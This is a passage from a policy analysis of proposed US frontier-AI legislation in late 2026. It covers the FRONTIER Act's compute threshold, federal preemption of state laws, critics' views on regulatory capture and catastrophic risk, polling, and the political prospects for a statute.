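Another objection is that AI changes faster than legislation. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. A legislature can respond by delegating the details. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its framework rules every year and revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete.

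The act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods halve that figure each year. After two years, a developer could produce it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the act. Congress would then have to amend the act, the slow process that delegation was meant to avoid.

Sceptics also argue that the evidence of catastrophic danger is too weak to justify drastic measures. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed AI incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will take decades. If that is right, interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good. The essay recommends making society more resilient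 and reducing uncertainty about the risks.

Carson (2026), who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that Congress should act while the incidents are still warnings. He mainly proposes compulsory incident reports, guaranteed access for auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests. The two sides disagree more about a ban than about reporting. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has good reason to want a full count of incidents, because a low count would support that view. Thin evidence is therefore a much better argument against the Sanders–Casar bill than against a reporting duty.

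Critics on the left and right suspect that the largest companies are writing rules to suit themselves. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary in Hot Air, claims that Anthropic is too closely connected to the evaluators it wants the law to empower. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue instead that because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangers, official testing may give companies a "stamp of approval" while they continue as before.

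The spending thresholds in these proposals would spare small competitors most of the costs, which addresses one part of the charge. A law is also not bad just because a company stands to gain from it. DNA suppliers, for example, want compulsory screening partly because careless competitors can undercut them. The provisions that restrain the largest developers are more revealing. Anthropic's draft bill was much more favourable to the company on the power to block a model than its chief executive's essays were.

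### How a federal floor can become a ceiling

Supporters of preemption want one national rule. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, prefers it to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Lawfare argues that because developers do not train a separate model for each state, a state that restricts training may change the product for the whole country, including for people who had no vote on the rule. This argument is strong for limits on training but weaker for disclosure and incident reports, since a company can send a report to California without changing its model.

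A federal safety law normally sets a floor that states may exceed. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days and left state law alone. California could still shorten the deadline to 48 hours, as its November plan proposes. If Congress also barred states from making rules on incident reporting, no state could require companies to report in less than 15 days, though companies could still choose to report sooner.

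In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation but set no federal standard. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports that Amodei warned this would bring "the worst of both worlds" because neither states nor the federal government would act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The FRONTIER Act offers a federal standard in exchange for stopping states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the existing California, New York and Illinois acts as targets, despite the word "new" in the bill. The June draft would have overridden state law for only three years, but the bill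 introduced in July has no such limit.

California's plan for state standards and licensed verifiers would almost certainly conflict with the bill. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws that do not single out developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it could probably continue. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal act, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend their lawsuits. This could weaken enforcement if the administration in office does not want to enforce the act strictly.

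Preemption would also keep states from improving on one another's laws, as they have been doing. Illinois added compulsory audits to California's model within a year, and the FRONTIER Act adopts a similar audit. OpenAI calls its own strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states build a baseline for Congress to copy, but the bill would stop states from developing that baseline further.

Congress could get most of the benefit of uniformity without a permanent ceiling, for instance by restoring the three-year limit or exempting stricter state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* took a middle position in June, accepting preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's framework, and only for the safety functions that law covered.

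### Polls and the November election

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". The question measures unease, not support for a particular law. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs, schoolwork or electricity prices, and the pollsters did not mention any downside of slowing down, such as losing ground to China. British support for embryo research rose when pollsters mentioned genetic disease, and a question about a specific AI bill could also produce a very different figure.

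Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. That figure combines two issues, and a voter worried about a data center's water use may have no opinion on frontier models. The poll also does not show which policies voters wanted. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, but these are better evidence of their views on local construction than on catastrophic risk.

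The election changed who will write the bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, and Abdul El-Sayed, who supports a ban on superintelligence, won a Senate seat. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

### The historical conditions in late 2026

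Of the factors in the earlier cases, a focusing event came closest to being necessary for a statute. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, public and easy to attribute, but it killed nobody, and its direct victim was a company. The closest precedent is the plague order of 1995, which also exposed a danger before anyone was hurt and led to a statute within 11 months. The valve failure at Davis-Besse, which was neglected, is a less encouraging precedent. Hugging Face disclosed the attack less than five months ago, and several of the earlier statutes took longer to pass, so the absence of a law does not yet show that the attack has failed to produce one.

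Congress has many AI safety proposals, but no single bill waiting as there was for drugs in 1937. Roll Call reported in September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up the pending bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The proposals range from incident reports to a complete ban, which may make agreement harder. Kahn found that moderates often voted against the more ambitious environmental bills that followed disasters. Baird wants a bipartisan commission to narrow the options within six months. This would help Congress prepare but would also give the alarm more time to fade.

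The industry wants some kind of law but is divided over the details, which is a more favourable position than in most of the earlier cases. Trust in self-policing has fallen among campaigners, many Democrats and some Republicans, but not among the leaders of the White House and the House of Representatives. The state laws create pressure for a national rule, much as Cambridge's ordinance did in the 1970s. They have also revived the dispute over preemption that helped stall the recombinant DNA bills. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak.

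AI still has no measurable safety standard comparable to a limit on boiler pressure. The 10²⁶ threshold determines which models a law covers, not whether they are safe. Congress has passed laws without such a standard before, but it then needed an agency able to judge safety. The government's main AI testing centre is part of NIST, which Baird notes is not a regulator. This lack of regulatory power could give Congress a reason to act. But if the administration keeps suspending individual models under its existing powers, some legislators may decide that no new statute is needed, as happened after Deepwater Horizon.

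The president's opposition is a bigger obstacle than any of these. The earlier American cases offer little guidance on it because presidents signed all the main statutes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, far more than the Democrats will have. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers matters such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs. The 1996 pathogen rules passed as part of a larger bill, and a short set of duties on audits and incident reports could pass the same way, in a bill that Trump wants to sign.
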